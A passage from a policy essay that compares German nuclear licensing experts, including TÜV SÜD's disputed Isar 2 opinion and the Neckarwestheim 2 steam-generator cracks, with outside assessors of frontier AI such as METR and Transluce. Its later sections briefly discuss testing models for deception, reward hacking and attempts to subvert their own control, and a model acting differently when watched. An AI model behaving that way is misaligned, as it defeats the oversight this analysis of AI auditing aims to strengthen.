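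As the last row of the table shows, a notified body both assesses the product and decides whether it can be sold, so it doesn't have to convince anyone else. In nuclear licensing, an official can still catch what the TÜV missed, but PIP's patients had no such safeguard.

Two disasters cannot show how often client-appointed assessors fail, because the thousands of certificates for sound implants and stable dams get little attention. The Gujarat trial is much better evidence of how common bad assessments can become. German nuclear licensing may also look better than it deserves, because a TÜV's mistake about a rare earthquake could have gone unnoticed until the plant closed. But the two cases show that a valuable brand is not enough to prevent bad assessments. Both TÜV groups had a great deal to lose, and neither found out in time what its own assessors had missed or, at Brumadinho, allegedly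 ignored.

Even a large damages claim may not make private assessors as careful as it is supposed to. The Munich claim is up to a fifth of TÜV SÜD's annual revenue, and 240 times the minimum insurance that Germany's 2002 ordinance required of an approved inspection body. But an engineer under pressure to sign this week may not worry much about a judgment that could come eight years later, in another country and against the parent company. Liability plays an even smaller part in nuclear licensing. Under the Paris Convention, which Germany applies, victims of a reactor accident can generally claim only from the operator, and not from a TÜV that overlooked the fault.

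## Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, two disputed TÜV opinions before the phase-out

In April 2022, while TÜV SÜD was still contesting the Brumadinho claims, Bavaria's environment ministry asked it for advice on Isar 2, a reactor near Landshut. Russia had attacked Ukraine six weeks earlier, and Germany feared a gas shortage. The law required the reactor to close at the end of the year, but the Bavarian government wanted to keep it running. In neighbouring Baden-Württemberg, a Green-led ministry had let Neckarwestheim 2 run for several years with corroding steam generators, on the advice of its own experts. Both ministries chose their own experts, as the Atomic Energy Act intends, but critics still distrusted their advice.

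### Seven days and seven pages

On 7 April the Bavarian ministry asked TÜV SÜD to describe and assess the technical measures needed to keep Isar 2 running, or to restart the Gundremmingen C reactor, which had closed at the end of 2021. TÜV SÜD answered on 14 April in a seven-page letter, *Bewertung der konkreten erforderlichen technischen Maßnahmen für einen Weiterbetrieb des KKI 2*.

The engineers covered only the fields in which they already worked as the state's authorised expert, and they started from the situation on 31 March. They left out fields that led to no technical measures, apart from a few special questions. TÜV SÜD checked GRS's notices about incidents at other plants and found that none of them, closed or still open, required any work at Isar 2 before 2023. It also estimated that the site's storage hall had room for spent fuel from at least five more operating cycles, or roughly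 five years.

TÜV SÜD concluded that Isar 2 met the safety and security rules, that the operator could carry out the remaining measures while the reactor ran, and that running it after 31 December raised no safety concerns.

The ministry's question made this answer more likely. An engineer can list measures for known deficiencies, but not for those nobody has looked for. The purpose of the ten-yearly safety review is to look for such deficiencies, and the last one at Isar 2 dated from 2009.

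Bavaria had also hired a lawyer, Raetzke (2022), who concluded in *Laufzeitverlängerung für Kernkraftwerke* that parliament could extend the reactors' lives without new licences or an environmental impact assessment. In May the ministry sent both opinions to the federal environment ministry, which had advised in March against an extension.

### The overdue safety review

The federal ministry replied in June with a detailed memo, BMUV (2022). It objected to asking whether the reactors were simply "safe" or "unsafe", because the answer depends on the standard and on how thoroughly the reactors have been checked against it. New federal safety requirements for nuclear plants had appeared in November 2012, three years after the last full review of Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2. Nobody had since compared any of the three plants as a whole with those requirements. The ministry estimated that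 a full comparison would take several years.

In the same memo, the ministry conceded that constant checks by the state authorities and their experts ensured that the plants had no technical defects. This is compatible with its main argument, because a pump can have no defects and still be weaker than a newer rule requires.

TÜV SÜD wrote in its letter that the absence of the overdue review did not show, from a safety point of view, that Isar 2 lacked the necessary precautions. The federal ministry objected that German experts are supposed to rely on evidence, not expectations. TÜV SÜD's statement is logically correct, but the operator, not its critics, has to prove whether the plant has the necessary precautions. TÜV SÜD had also gone further by declaring that Isar 2 met the rules. If it meant all of the 2012 requirements, it needed the comparison that, according to the ministry, nobody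 had made.

Bavaria argued that the review was meant to find improvements beyond the precautions the law requires, and that it could take place while the reactor ran. Gerrit Niehaus, head of nuclear safety at the federal ministry, rejected this in a letter to his Bavarian counterpart. Niehaus (2022), in *Gewährleistung der Versorgungssicherheit im Bereich Elektrizität*, pointed out that the reactor could then run for a time with unrecognised deficits. He also accused Bavaria of reviving a legal view that the courts had rejected, under which citizens had no protection against so-called residual risks. The ministry's memo cites the Federal Administrative Court's 2008 ruling on the Brunsbüttel storage hall, where the judges held that any safety measure required by the state of science and technology is part of the necessary precautions.

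Niehaus had the stronger argument, but his ministry was partly responsible for the missing evidence. Every state had to agree to the 2012 requirements, and Bavaria did so only after the others accepted a sentence saying that publishing them was no reason for a separate safety review. The federal ministry accepted this and never asked for one. To skip the review due in 2019, an operator had to make a binding promise to close within three years, and it lost the right to produce electricity on the date it had named. The ministry reasonably took this as a sign of how important the review was under the law.

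The strongest support for the ministry came from the power companies. In March 2022 the heads of E.ON, RWE and EnBW had told the federal government that running the reactors longer made sense only with a less thorough safety analysis or without extensive upgrades. They also wanted the state to take over the risks, costs and decisions, almost as if it owned the plants. The companies had planned for closure and did not want to reverse course, so they had good reason to demand favourable terms, and their position does not prove that Isar 2 had deficiencies. But they expected more trouble from a normal safety review than TÜV SÜD, their assessor, did, which casts some doubt on its opinion.

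Niehaus raised another risk that TÜV SÜD's engineers had not been asked about. The companies had planned their staffing around the end of operation and the start of dismantling, so an abrupt change of plan could leave a plant short of experienced people even if its equipment was sound.

### The environmental groups' objections

BUND Naturschutz (2022), the Bavarian branch of an environmental association, complained in August that TÜV SÜD had written the opinion in less than a week and cited no sources, and that only three of its pages dealt with Isar 2. The group also noted that Markus Söder, the Bavarian premier, and Friedrich Merz, then the federal opposition leader, were relying on the opinion to justify keeping the reactor running.

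The speed is the weakest part of this complaint, because TÜV SÜD had worked on the plant for years and an engineer who knows the open items can list them in an afternoon. The missing references matter more, because an official in Bonn who doubted that a particular GRS notice was settled could not look up the test report behind that conclusion, and the neighbours had even less information.

A few days later the group joined Greenpeace and the Munich environmental institute in BUND Naturschutz's *Umweltverbände* (2022), a statement opposing any extension. They argued that running the reactor longer would be dangerous and, contrary to Raetzke, unlawful. They also stressed that the last full review was 13 years old.

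Greenpeace and its allies were campaigners, and BUND's national organisation had also hired an expert, the physicist Oda Becker. Her study for BUND, *Risiken einer Laufzeitverlängerung* (Becker 2022), has a section on TÜV SÜD's assessment. By the summer, Bavaria had paid for two opinions that supported its position, and BUND had paid for one that opposed an extension. The two sides had not jointly chosen any of the three experts.

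TÜV SÜD also had its own record at the plant to defend. If it had found that the reactor needed urgent work before running into 2023, it would have faced the question of why the reactor had been allowed to run in 2022.

### Memos between the ministries

Officials at the federal ministry could also be suspected of having shaped their advice to fit a decision already made. In 2024 the Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry into how the government had handled the nuclear question after Russia's attack on Ukraine.

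Even before the war, BMUV's *Abschaltung der letzten Atomkraftwerke Ende des Jahres 2022* (2022), an internal briefing of 9 February, examined whether the last three reactors could legally and practically run beyond the end of the year. The motion for the inquiry, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, describes what followed. One memo reached a fairly favourable conclusion. In another, on 3 March, the head of the nuclear safety department found that an extension could not be justified on safety grounds. The economics ministry produced a memo on electricity supply and gas savings the same day, and on 7 March the two ministries jointly advised against an extension.

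A head of department is entitled to disagree with a memo, and may well know more than its author. But when a conclusion about the safety of three reactors changes within days, engineers should be able to check the reason, such as a load case missing from the first memo. The overdue review is a serious reason, though everyone in the ministry had known about it for years.

According to the Greens' parliamentary group, the argument within the government ended on 17 October 2022, when the chancellor ordered that all three reactors should run for another three and a half months. Parliament agreed on 11 November. The ministry changed its position again and now relied on continuous supervision to make up for the missing review. TÜV SÜD had written much the same in April, but about a period that could last five fuel cycles instead of fifteen weeks. A shorter extension gives a hidden deficit less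 time to cause harm. Even so, both governments accepted the missing review once they wanted the reactors to run.

The committee returned to the subject in late 2024. The Bundestag's *Sicherheitsaspekte der Entscheidungsalternativen zum Primärenergiemix nach dem 24. Februar 2022* (2024), an opinion written for one of its hearings, discusses what the missing review meant for safety. Niehaus gave evidence that December, according to the witness list in the Bundestag's *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 20/18* (2024). In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des 2. Untersuchungsausschusses der 20. Wahlperiode* (2025), the committee formally recommended only that parliament take note of its report. The inquiry could examine how officials had reached their advice, but it could not carry out the missing review, because all three reactors had by then been closed for almost two years.

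### Cracks at Neckarwestheim 2

The dispute at Neckarwestheim 2 was about a specific fault that inspectors had found. In a pressurised water reactor, hot radioactive water from the core flows through thousands of thin metal tubes in the steam generators. Clean water around the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. Only the tube wall, little more than a millimetre thick, separates the radioactive water from the clean water.

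If a tube breaks, reactor water pours into the steam circuit. The pressure there can rise until valves open to the outside and radioactive steam escapes, bypassing the containment. The lost water also doesn't collect at the bottom of the containment, where the emergency pumps could recirculate it. The designers planned for one broken tube, which the crew can control by quickly lowering the pressure in the reactor. Several broken tubes at once are much harder to control. Dieter Majer, a former nuclear supervisor at the federal environment ministry, warned that a break could lead to a core melt.

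An assessment published by .ausgestrahlt explains how the corrosion started. Corrosion products settle in parts of the steam generator where the water hardly moves. Salts from the boiling water build up in these deposits and in narrow gaps, where they can form acids or alkalis. A corrosive liquid and tension in the metal can together cause stress corrosion cracking. When the plant cools down, some of the salts dissolve again, so chemists can measure them. At Neckarwestheim 2, the readings for calcium and sulphate had risen over the years, and those for chloride were slightly high.

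Inspectors look for cracks by pushing a probe through the tubes while the reactor is off. A coil in the probe induces small electric currents in the tube wall, and a crack disturbs them. The inspectors have to estimate the crack's depth from this disturbance, and they can miss a shallow crack.

EnBW, the operator, found cracked tubes in 2018 and plugged them at both ends to keep reactor water out. In 2019 it found more, which showed that the problem had continued, and plugged those too. Plugging takes a weak tube out of service but does not remove the deposits around the other tubes.

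### Would a leak come before a break?

EnBW argued that a cracked tube would leak before it broke, so instruments would detect traces of radioactivity in the steam and the crew could shut down the reactor in time. The state ministry and its experts accepted this reasoning and let the reactor restart.

Whether it is right depends largely on the shape of the crack. The pressure difference between the inside and the outside of a tube pulls it apart lengthwise with a stress of about

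*σ* = Δ*p* × *r* / 2*t*

where Δ*p* is the pressure difference, *r* the radius of the tube and *t* the thickness of its wall. Take rounded figures of 9 megapascals (about 90 atmospheres), 10 millimetres and 1.2 millimetres. The stress is then 37.5 megapascals. Suppose the metal tears at 300.

A crack that goes through the wall along a quarter of the circumference leaves three quarters of the metal to carry the load. Ignoring bending, the stress rises to 50 megapascals. The tube leaks but is far from breaking, as EnBW argued.

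A crack that runs all the way round the tube but only 80% of the way through its wall is more dangerous. The stress in the remaining metal is about 188 megapascals, so the tube holds, and it doesn't leak because the crack hasn't reached the other side. If a steam pipe then breaks elsewhere in the plant, the pressure outside the tube collapses and the pressure difference across its wall rises to about 15.5 megapascals. The stress jumps to about 323 megapascals, and the tube tears with no earlier leak to warn the operators.

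Real cracks are less regular, and a full analysis has to include bending and the way the metal stretches. But the example shows why EnBW's argument could not rely on leak detection alone. It also needed inspections that catch deep cracks and a reliable upper limit on how fast a small crack can grow before the next inspection. If inspectors miss cracks up to 20% of the wall thickness deep, and the fastest crack grows by another 40% of the wall thickness in a year, no crack reaches 80%, the dangerous depth in my example.

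 If the fastest crack grows by 70%, one can.

The critics did not trust that limit while the salts were still there. They also reasonably argued that several tubes could fail together. The same deposits surround many tubes, and a sudden loss of pressure strains them all at once, so two weak tubes are not independent risks. Inspectors found similar damage at Emsland, and critics suspected it at Isar 2.

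BUND Baden-Württemberg applied to have the operating licence withdrawn immediately. Failing that, it wanted the reactor to stay off until EnBW had replaced the damaged steam generators. This would probably have meant closure too, because few companies would buy new steam generators for a reactor so close to its legal closing date.

Neither demand stopped the reactor, which ran until the final shutdown in April 2023. Under the Wyhl judgment of 1985, judges could not decide for themselves which model of crack growth was better. This rule favors a ministry with many expert opinions on file, whether or not the opinions are right.

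### Sound judgement or accommodation?

Each ministry relied on an opinion that suited its decision, but the Isar 2 case is more suspicious. Söder's government wanted the reactor to run, and TÜV SÜD gave it the opinion it hoped for. The Greens in Baden-Württemberg wanted to end nuclear power, and a finding that Neckarwestheim 2's steam generators were unsafe would have given them a lawful reason to close the reactor early, but they accepted the opposite finding. This is some evidence that the ministry followed its experts instead of influencing them, although it also had a reason to avoid a dispute with EnBW over a reactor that would soon close anyway.

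The experts at Neckarwestheim also made claims that could be disproved at the next inspection. If EnBW's analysis implied that no crack would grow beyond half the wall thickness in a year, and inspectors then found one at 80%, the analysis would have been wrong. The ministry could have asked for a written forecast like this before each restart and published it next to the results. TÜV SÜD's "no concerns" at Isar 2 included no comparable number that anyone could check.

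Engineers could still gather some of the evidence from the closed steam generators at Neckarwestheim 2 by cutting out tubes that passed the last inspection and examining them under a microscope. If they picked 300 at random and found no deep crack, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the tubes had one. More than a hundred tubes could still have deep cracks, so the engineers should also take samples from the places where deposits collect. Several deep cracks in tubes that had passed would show that the ministry had relied too much on the inspections.

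An organisation that had never worked for Bavaria or the operator could compare Isar 2's documents with the 2012 requirements. Any gap that would have needed work before 2023 would count against TÜV SÜD, while finding no such gap would suggest that the federal ministry had worried too much about the missing review. The drafts of the April letter and the messages between the TÜV and the Bavarian ministry would help in judging motive. If an engineer's reservation appears in the first draft but not the last, someone should be able to name the test or calculation that justified removing it.

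## Private assessors of AI systems compared with the German nuclear experts

The TÜVs would like a role in AI similar to the one they had with reactors. On 21 September 2026 their trade association, the TÜV-Verband, called for mandatory tests of the most powerful AI models before release, to be carried out by either public authorities or independent bodies working under a public commission. The association's president, Dirk Stenkamp, pointed to recent safety incidents involving new models.

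No such duty exists yet. In late 2026, the outside assessors with the deepest access to the leading American models are small specialist organisations, and they have that access because the developers grant it voluntarily.

### What the TÜVs sell and what they want

From 2027 any company can order a certificate from the TÜVs' joint programme for AI systems. According to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, a press release from November 2026, the certificate shows which quality and safety requirements a system meets in a particular use. The programme's pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, from the care sector.

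None of the three is known for developing frontier models, the most powerful AI models. A TÜV engineer who knows industrial robots may judge better than an AI researcher what happens when software stops a conveyor belt at the wrong moment. But the pilot provides little evidence that the TÜVs could find out whether a frontier model deceives its testers.

The TÜV-Verband sets out its wider plans in *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper written with TÜV AI.Lab, the TÜVs' joint AI company. It calls for independent tests, European testing expertise and a binding international framework. According to *Frontier-KI*, an article in the trade magazine manage it, the testing would cover development, release and operation, and specialists from the TÜVs' traditional fields would help where AI runs factories, transport or energy supply. The magazine stresses that this is a political demand, not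 current law. The news report *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) adds that the TÜVs think involving testers only during development is not enough.

If a public authority commissioned the testers, they would have roughly the same position as a TÜV under the Atomic Energy Act. That is a better proposal than letting developers hire their own certifiers, and the association deserves credit for including it.

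It would also create a market for the association's members. Entries in the Bundestag's lobbying register show this interest fairly openly. The TÜV-Verband's *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* (2025) lists legal and planning certainty for independent testers among the association's aims for Germany's AI law. TÜV Rheinland's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) describes lobbying on EU rules from the testing bodies' point of view, including the rules for testing general-purpose models. TÜV Saarland, a smaller TÜV, already sells a seal for AI applications. Its flyer, *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), promises that the TÜV name will strengthen customers' trust.

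The association also reports that 73% of its survey respondents say that voluntary AI certificates and seals from independent bodies are important. They risked nothing by agreeing, so the figure is weak evidence that such certificates work.

A financial interest in compulsory AI testing doesn't make private assessors wrong to demand it. The boiler associations also earned money from compulsory inspections, and those inspections very probably prevented explosions. But a government that wants to know how much testing AI needs should also ask people who won't be paid to do the testing.

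### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on notified bodies, the kind of assessor that certified PIP's breast implants, to check some products. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. For most of these uses, the developer checks its own system and declares that it complies.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. Their developers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, which they normally choose themselves. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, goes through that product's usual assessment, and the notified body must cover the AI as well.

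The Act gives a notified body better tools than TÜV Rheinland used at PIP. The body examines the developer's quality system and technical documentation, and it can get access to the training and test data. If it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it has to run its own. It can also demand access to the trained model if every other reasonable way of checking has failed.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules require a system to be "accurate", but a notified body can hardly check this until someone has settled how to measure accuracy.

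General-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, come under separate rules and don't need a notified body's approval. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises this and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, developers should also use independent outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

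Article 92 of the Act comes much closer to German nuclear law. It allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, or to appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and to demand access to the model and its source code. The Commission can use this power when a developer's information is insufficient or when the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, whereas a German ministry consulted the TÜV routinely.

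Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, passed its final stage in parliament in July 2026. The TÜV-Verband's paper *KI-MIG* welcomes the decision to concentrate market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates telecoms and energy networks. One large agency should find it easier to hire AI specialists than sixteen state ministries would, since the smallest nuclear authority might have had five people. But the Bundesnetzagentur will mainly supervise AI systems in use, because the AI Office in Brussels is responsible for general-purpose models.

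Germany's National Security Council has also decided to set up an AI Security Institute. The TÜV-Verband responded by asking for close links between research and practice. The institute could become something like GRS, doing its own research with the federal government as its client. If it is ever to check a TÜV's work, the government should not give the TÜVs a 46% stake in it, as they have in GRS.

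### METR at Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has the broadest access of any outside assessor described here. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like" access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture on narrower terms.

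Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety information because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The assessors are supposed to see the unpublished information and tell the public what they conclude from it. They should be experts in frontier models, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

METR meets the financial condition better than most assessors. According to its website, it runs on donations, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. This arrangement creates fewer conflicts of interest than that of a TÜV, which depends on a state ministry and may also inspect the operator's boilers. METR's donors could still have wishes of their own, as the buyers of the Wyhl bonds did.

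Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. On 5 November METR published its findings on how far AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Such acceleration matters because models that help build their successors could become dangerous faster than anybody can test them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by reporting that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers.

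METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind. But the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and other specialists can't judge whether METR chose the right one without seeing that evidence.

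On the same day, METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low but, unlike Anthropic, finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR thus publicly disagreed with the company that had given it access, though the disagreement had fairly minor consequences for Anthropic because METR did not conclude that any model had to be withdrawn.

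Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded assessors with the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and close social ties to AI company staff, and because Anthropic could take back any power METR has over it. Some METR staff do have strong ties of this kind, which METR discloses. METR also works from a research centre that hosts employees of AI companies.

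The point about power is the best of these. A bank supervisor works for an authority that can punish the bank. Section 19 of the Atomic Energy Act let a TÜV engineer enter a reactor at any time, even if the operator disliked the last report, whereas METR's engineers can enter Anthropic's office because Anthropic agreed to it.

The complaint about social ties is harder to act on. Frontier AI is as small a field as reactor engineering was in the 1970s, and excluding everyone who has friends at an AI company would remove many of the people who know where to look. It would be easier to exclude only those who have lived with or dated the people they assess, and much less expertise would be lost. This is roughly the standard Gyges draws from accounting.

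### OpenAI's pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-level" access too. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, including cooling-off periods. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion. He points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the company presented the pilot as fulfilling a different and weaker commitment, the White House Accord, in which AI companies had pledged to work with independent evaluators.

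In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab and one of the assessors, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has published its terms in unusual detail.

Its staff get six weeks on site from early December 2026 to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything else, and it had to approve each member of the team.

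Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

The second restriction does more damage. A model that only employees use can still write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Suppose Transluce finds that the tests work well on a released model and badly on a stronger internal one. The public would read only the finding about the released model. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with influence will read the rest. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment.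 The German equivalent would have been for the TÜV to send its opinion to the reactor operator's supervisory board instead of the ministry.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which a team of six has four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The team will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use and whether anyone could detect it in the model's reasoning. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

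Part of this overlaps with Transluce's assignment, since both teams will ask how good the tests are. OpenAI could use the overlap by giving both teams the same released model and questions, without letting either see the other's answers. That would be a cheap version of the repeated expert opinion that German ministries could have ordered from GRS.

### The four arrangements side by side

| | German nuclear licensing | AI Act, notified body | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
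|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor? | State ministry | Usually the developer | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff |
| Who pays? | Ministry, which reclaims the cost from the operator | Developer | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Who sets the scope? | Ministry | EU law | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Transluce and OpenAI, by agreement |
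| What access? | Entry at any time, tests and information as a legal right | Documents and data; the model itself as a last resort | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, tests and transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Who may publish? | Mainly the ministry | The detailed assessment normally stays confidential | METR, after redactions | Transluce, after redactions and only on released models |
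| Who decides? | Ministry | Notified body, on the certificate | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Can a second expert check? | Yes, if the ministry wants one | Yes, if an authority investigates later | Only if Anthropic grants access | Only if OpenAI grants access |

The embedded assessors compare well with the German experts on money and publication. A TÜV sends its opinion to a ministry, and the plant's neighbours may never see it, while METR and Transluce write for the public from the start. The embedded assessors do worse in a serious dispute. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, it could write a strongly worded report, but Anthropic would decide how to respond and which evidence the public could read.

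By contrast, the notified body's refusal has legal force, because the developer can't sell a system without a certificate when the law requires one. But the body can lose the developer as a customer, and few outsiders normally read its report.

### Proposals for accredited auditors

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes from other industries to decide who should assess advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most important safety tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Their reasons are the size of the risk, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of checking developers' claims. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, security and "black-box" tests, in which the tester sees only a model's answers.

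In Germany, private engineers did the most sensitive calculations on a reactor, while the state made the licensing decision. This arrangement handled confidential documents well enough, so secrecy alone is no reason to exclude private assessors of AI systems. But Stein and colleagues are right that the state also needs its own staff. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States may need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. Without them, an authority would end up approving whatever the private experts sent.

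*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger role for private bodies. The government would authorise and supervise them, and they would certify developers who chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. This protection gives companies a strong reason to join, but also a strong reason to look for the least demanding certifier. The supervising authority would therefore have to compare certifiers' results, which would require some assessments of its own.

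A more modest idea is to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Most frontier developers have one, setting out what they will do if a model reaches certain dangerous abilities. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine how an outsider could do this check. They expect reviews to increase compliance and outsiders' confidence, but warn of extra cost, leaks and damage to the company's reputation. Reputational damage is partly the purpose of a review. A bigger weakness is that a company can follow a weak framework perfectly, just as a new pump can match an outdated specification.

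*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest covers audits of limited duration, and the highest requires continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Such labels would have helped at PIP, where it sounded reassuring that TÜV Rheinland had audited the factory. A label stating that the audit would not detect lies about the gel would have led someone to have the gel tested in a laboratory.

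All these schemes depend on accreditation or something like it. The TÜV-Verband's *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026) treats it as essential to the EU's single market. An accreditor can check whether a laboratory measures gel correctly only because chemists agree on the method, whereas much of the task of assessing frontier AI is still undefined.

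Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute. Good scores on a safety benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

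She is right that a certificate would promise too much at present, but that doesn't mean inspection should wait. Boiler inspectors started work years before national rules existed, but they could share what they found about cracks. Cotra's main demand is that the evidence about risk be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. Redacting most of the best evidence makes that process much slower, even when each redaction has a sensible reason.

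### How far the comparison holds

There are few AI developers, just as Germany had only a handful of reactor operators. The small number mattered less in Germany because the operators were not the TÜVs' clients for nuclear opinions. An embedded assessor that falls out with Anthropic cannot study Anthropic's unreleased models elsewhere. If the assessor has five paying customers of similar size, losing one over a dispute also costs it a fifth of its income.

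Speed is a more serious problem. TÜV engineers got to know a plant over decades, and most of what they had learned about its pipes was still true the following year. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared 113 days later. That would be quick for a reactor, but at an AI company it can mean that the public learns about a warning threshold after employees have moved on to the next model. Standing contracts like the TÜVs' framework agreements would help more than six-week pilots.

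Private AI assessment still has far fewer staff than German nuclear licensing had. German authorities and their experts together needed 30 to 40 people a year for one reactor of a familiar type, while METR has six people at Anthropic. Forty assessors at $500,000 a year each would cost $20 million a year per developer, a large expense for a charity but a very small one for a company that trains frontier models.

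Testing AI models just before release raises a problem familiar from Mülheim-Kärlich. By the time a finished model reaches a compulsory pre-release test, the developer has paid for the training and may have announced a date, so refusing release is as painful as refusing the last partial licence. A refusal may also come too late to prevent some of the harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught recent incidents, including one involving the AI platform Hugging Face, because these arose much earlier in development. A model could also do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it sells or supplies what it recommends, but the argument is sound. The TÜVs' plan to test in every phase would address the problem if somebody had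 the power to stop the work in the early phases too.

An AI model, unlike a reactor, might behave better because an inspector is watching. Suppose assessors run 1,000 tests and see no attempt at sabotage. They can be 95% confident that the true rate in such tests is below about 0.3%. If employees give the model a million tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to 3,000 attempts daily. The calculation also assumes that the model acts the same way at work as in the test, which is in doubt if it can tell the two apart. Assessors would therefore learn more from access to training records and real internal use than from another thousand tests.

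Assessors also have to be careful about the tools they use. METR uses access and tokens from AI companies in its evaluations, research and engineering, which is hard to avoid because testing a model requires running it. But an assessor who uses a model to read thousands of its own transcripts may inherit its blind spots, just as two teams of engineers running the same computer code would reproduce the same bug. Having a competitor's model read the transcripts as well would help.

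The largest difference is that a German reactor could not start without a licence, so the TÜV's opinion went to an official who had to consider it in deciding whether to grant one. No EU authority has to approve a general-purpose model before release, and the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI report to companies that remain free to proceed whatever the findings. Bonn and the states quarrelled, with ministers picking experts to suit themselves, because the experts' opinions had consequences.

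### Why use private assessors at all?

The best reason to use private assessors is that they are the ones who can do the work now. An authority that started hiring today would compete with AI companies for the same few specialists, and the German federal ministry struggled to hire even ordinary engineers. METR already gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. A public inspector with full legal powers but no expertise would find little, as Prussian building officials did when they inspected boilers from the outside.

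The assessors have also been more open than most TÜVs. METR told the public where it disagreed with Anthropic and how much evidence was missing. In its letter on Isar 2, TÜV SÜD cited no sources and said it had "no concerns". In December 2026, the realistic alternative to outside assessment is a developer's own risk report that nobody checks, which is worse than a report that six outsiders have read with access to the company's internal data.

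Gyges suspects that embedded assessors may serve to keep real oversight away, and Transluce warns that assessments like its own cannot replace other forms of oversight. Some factory owners liked the boiler associations as a way to keep real oversight away, but the associations still became useful to the state once it set terms for them.

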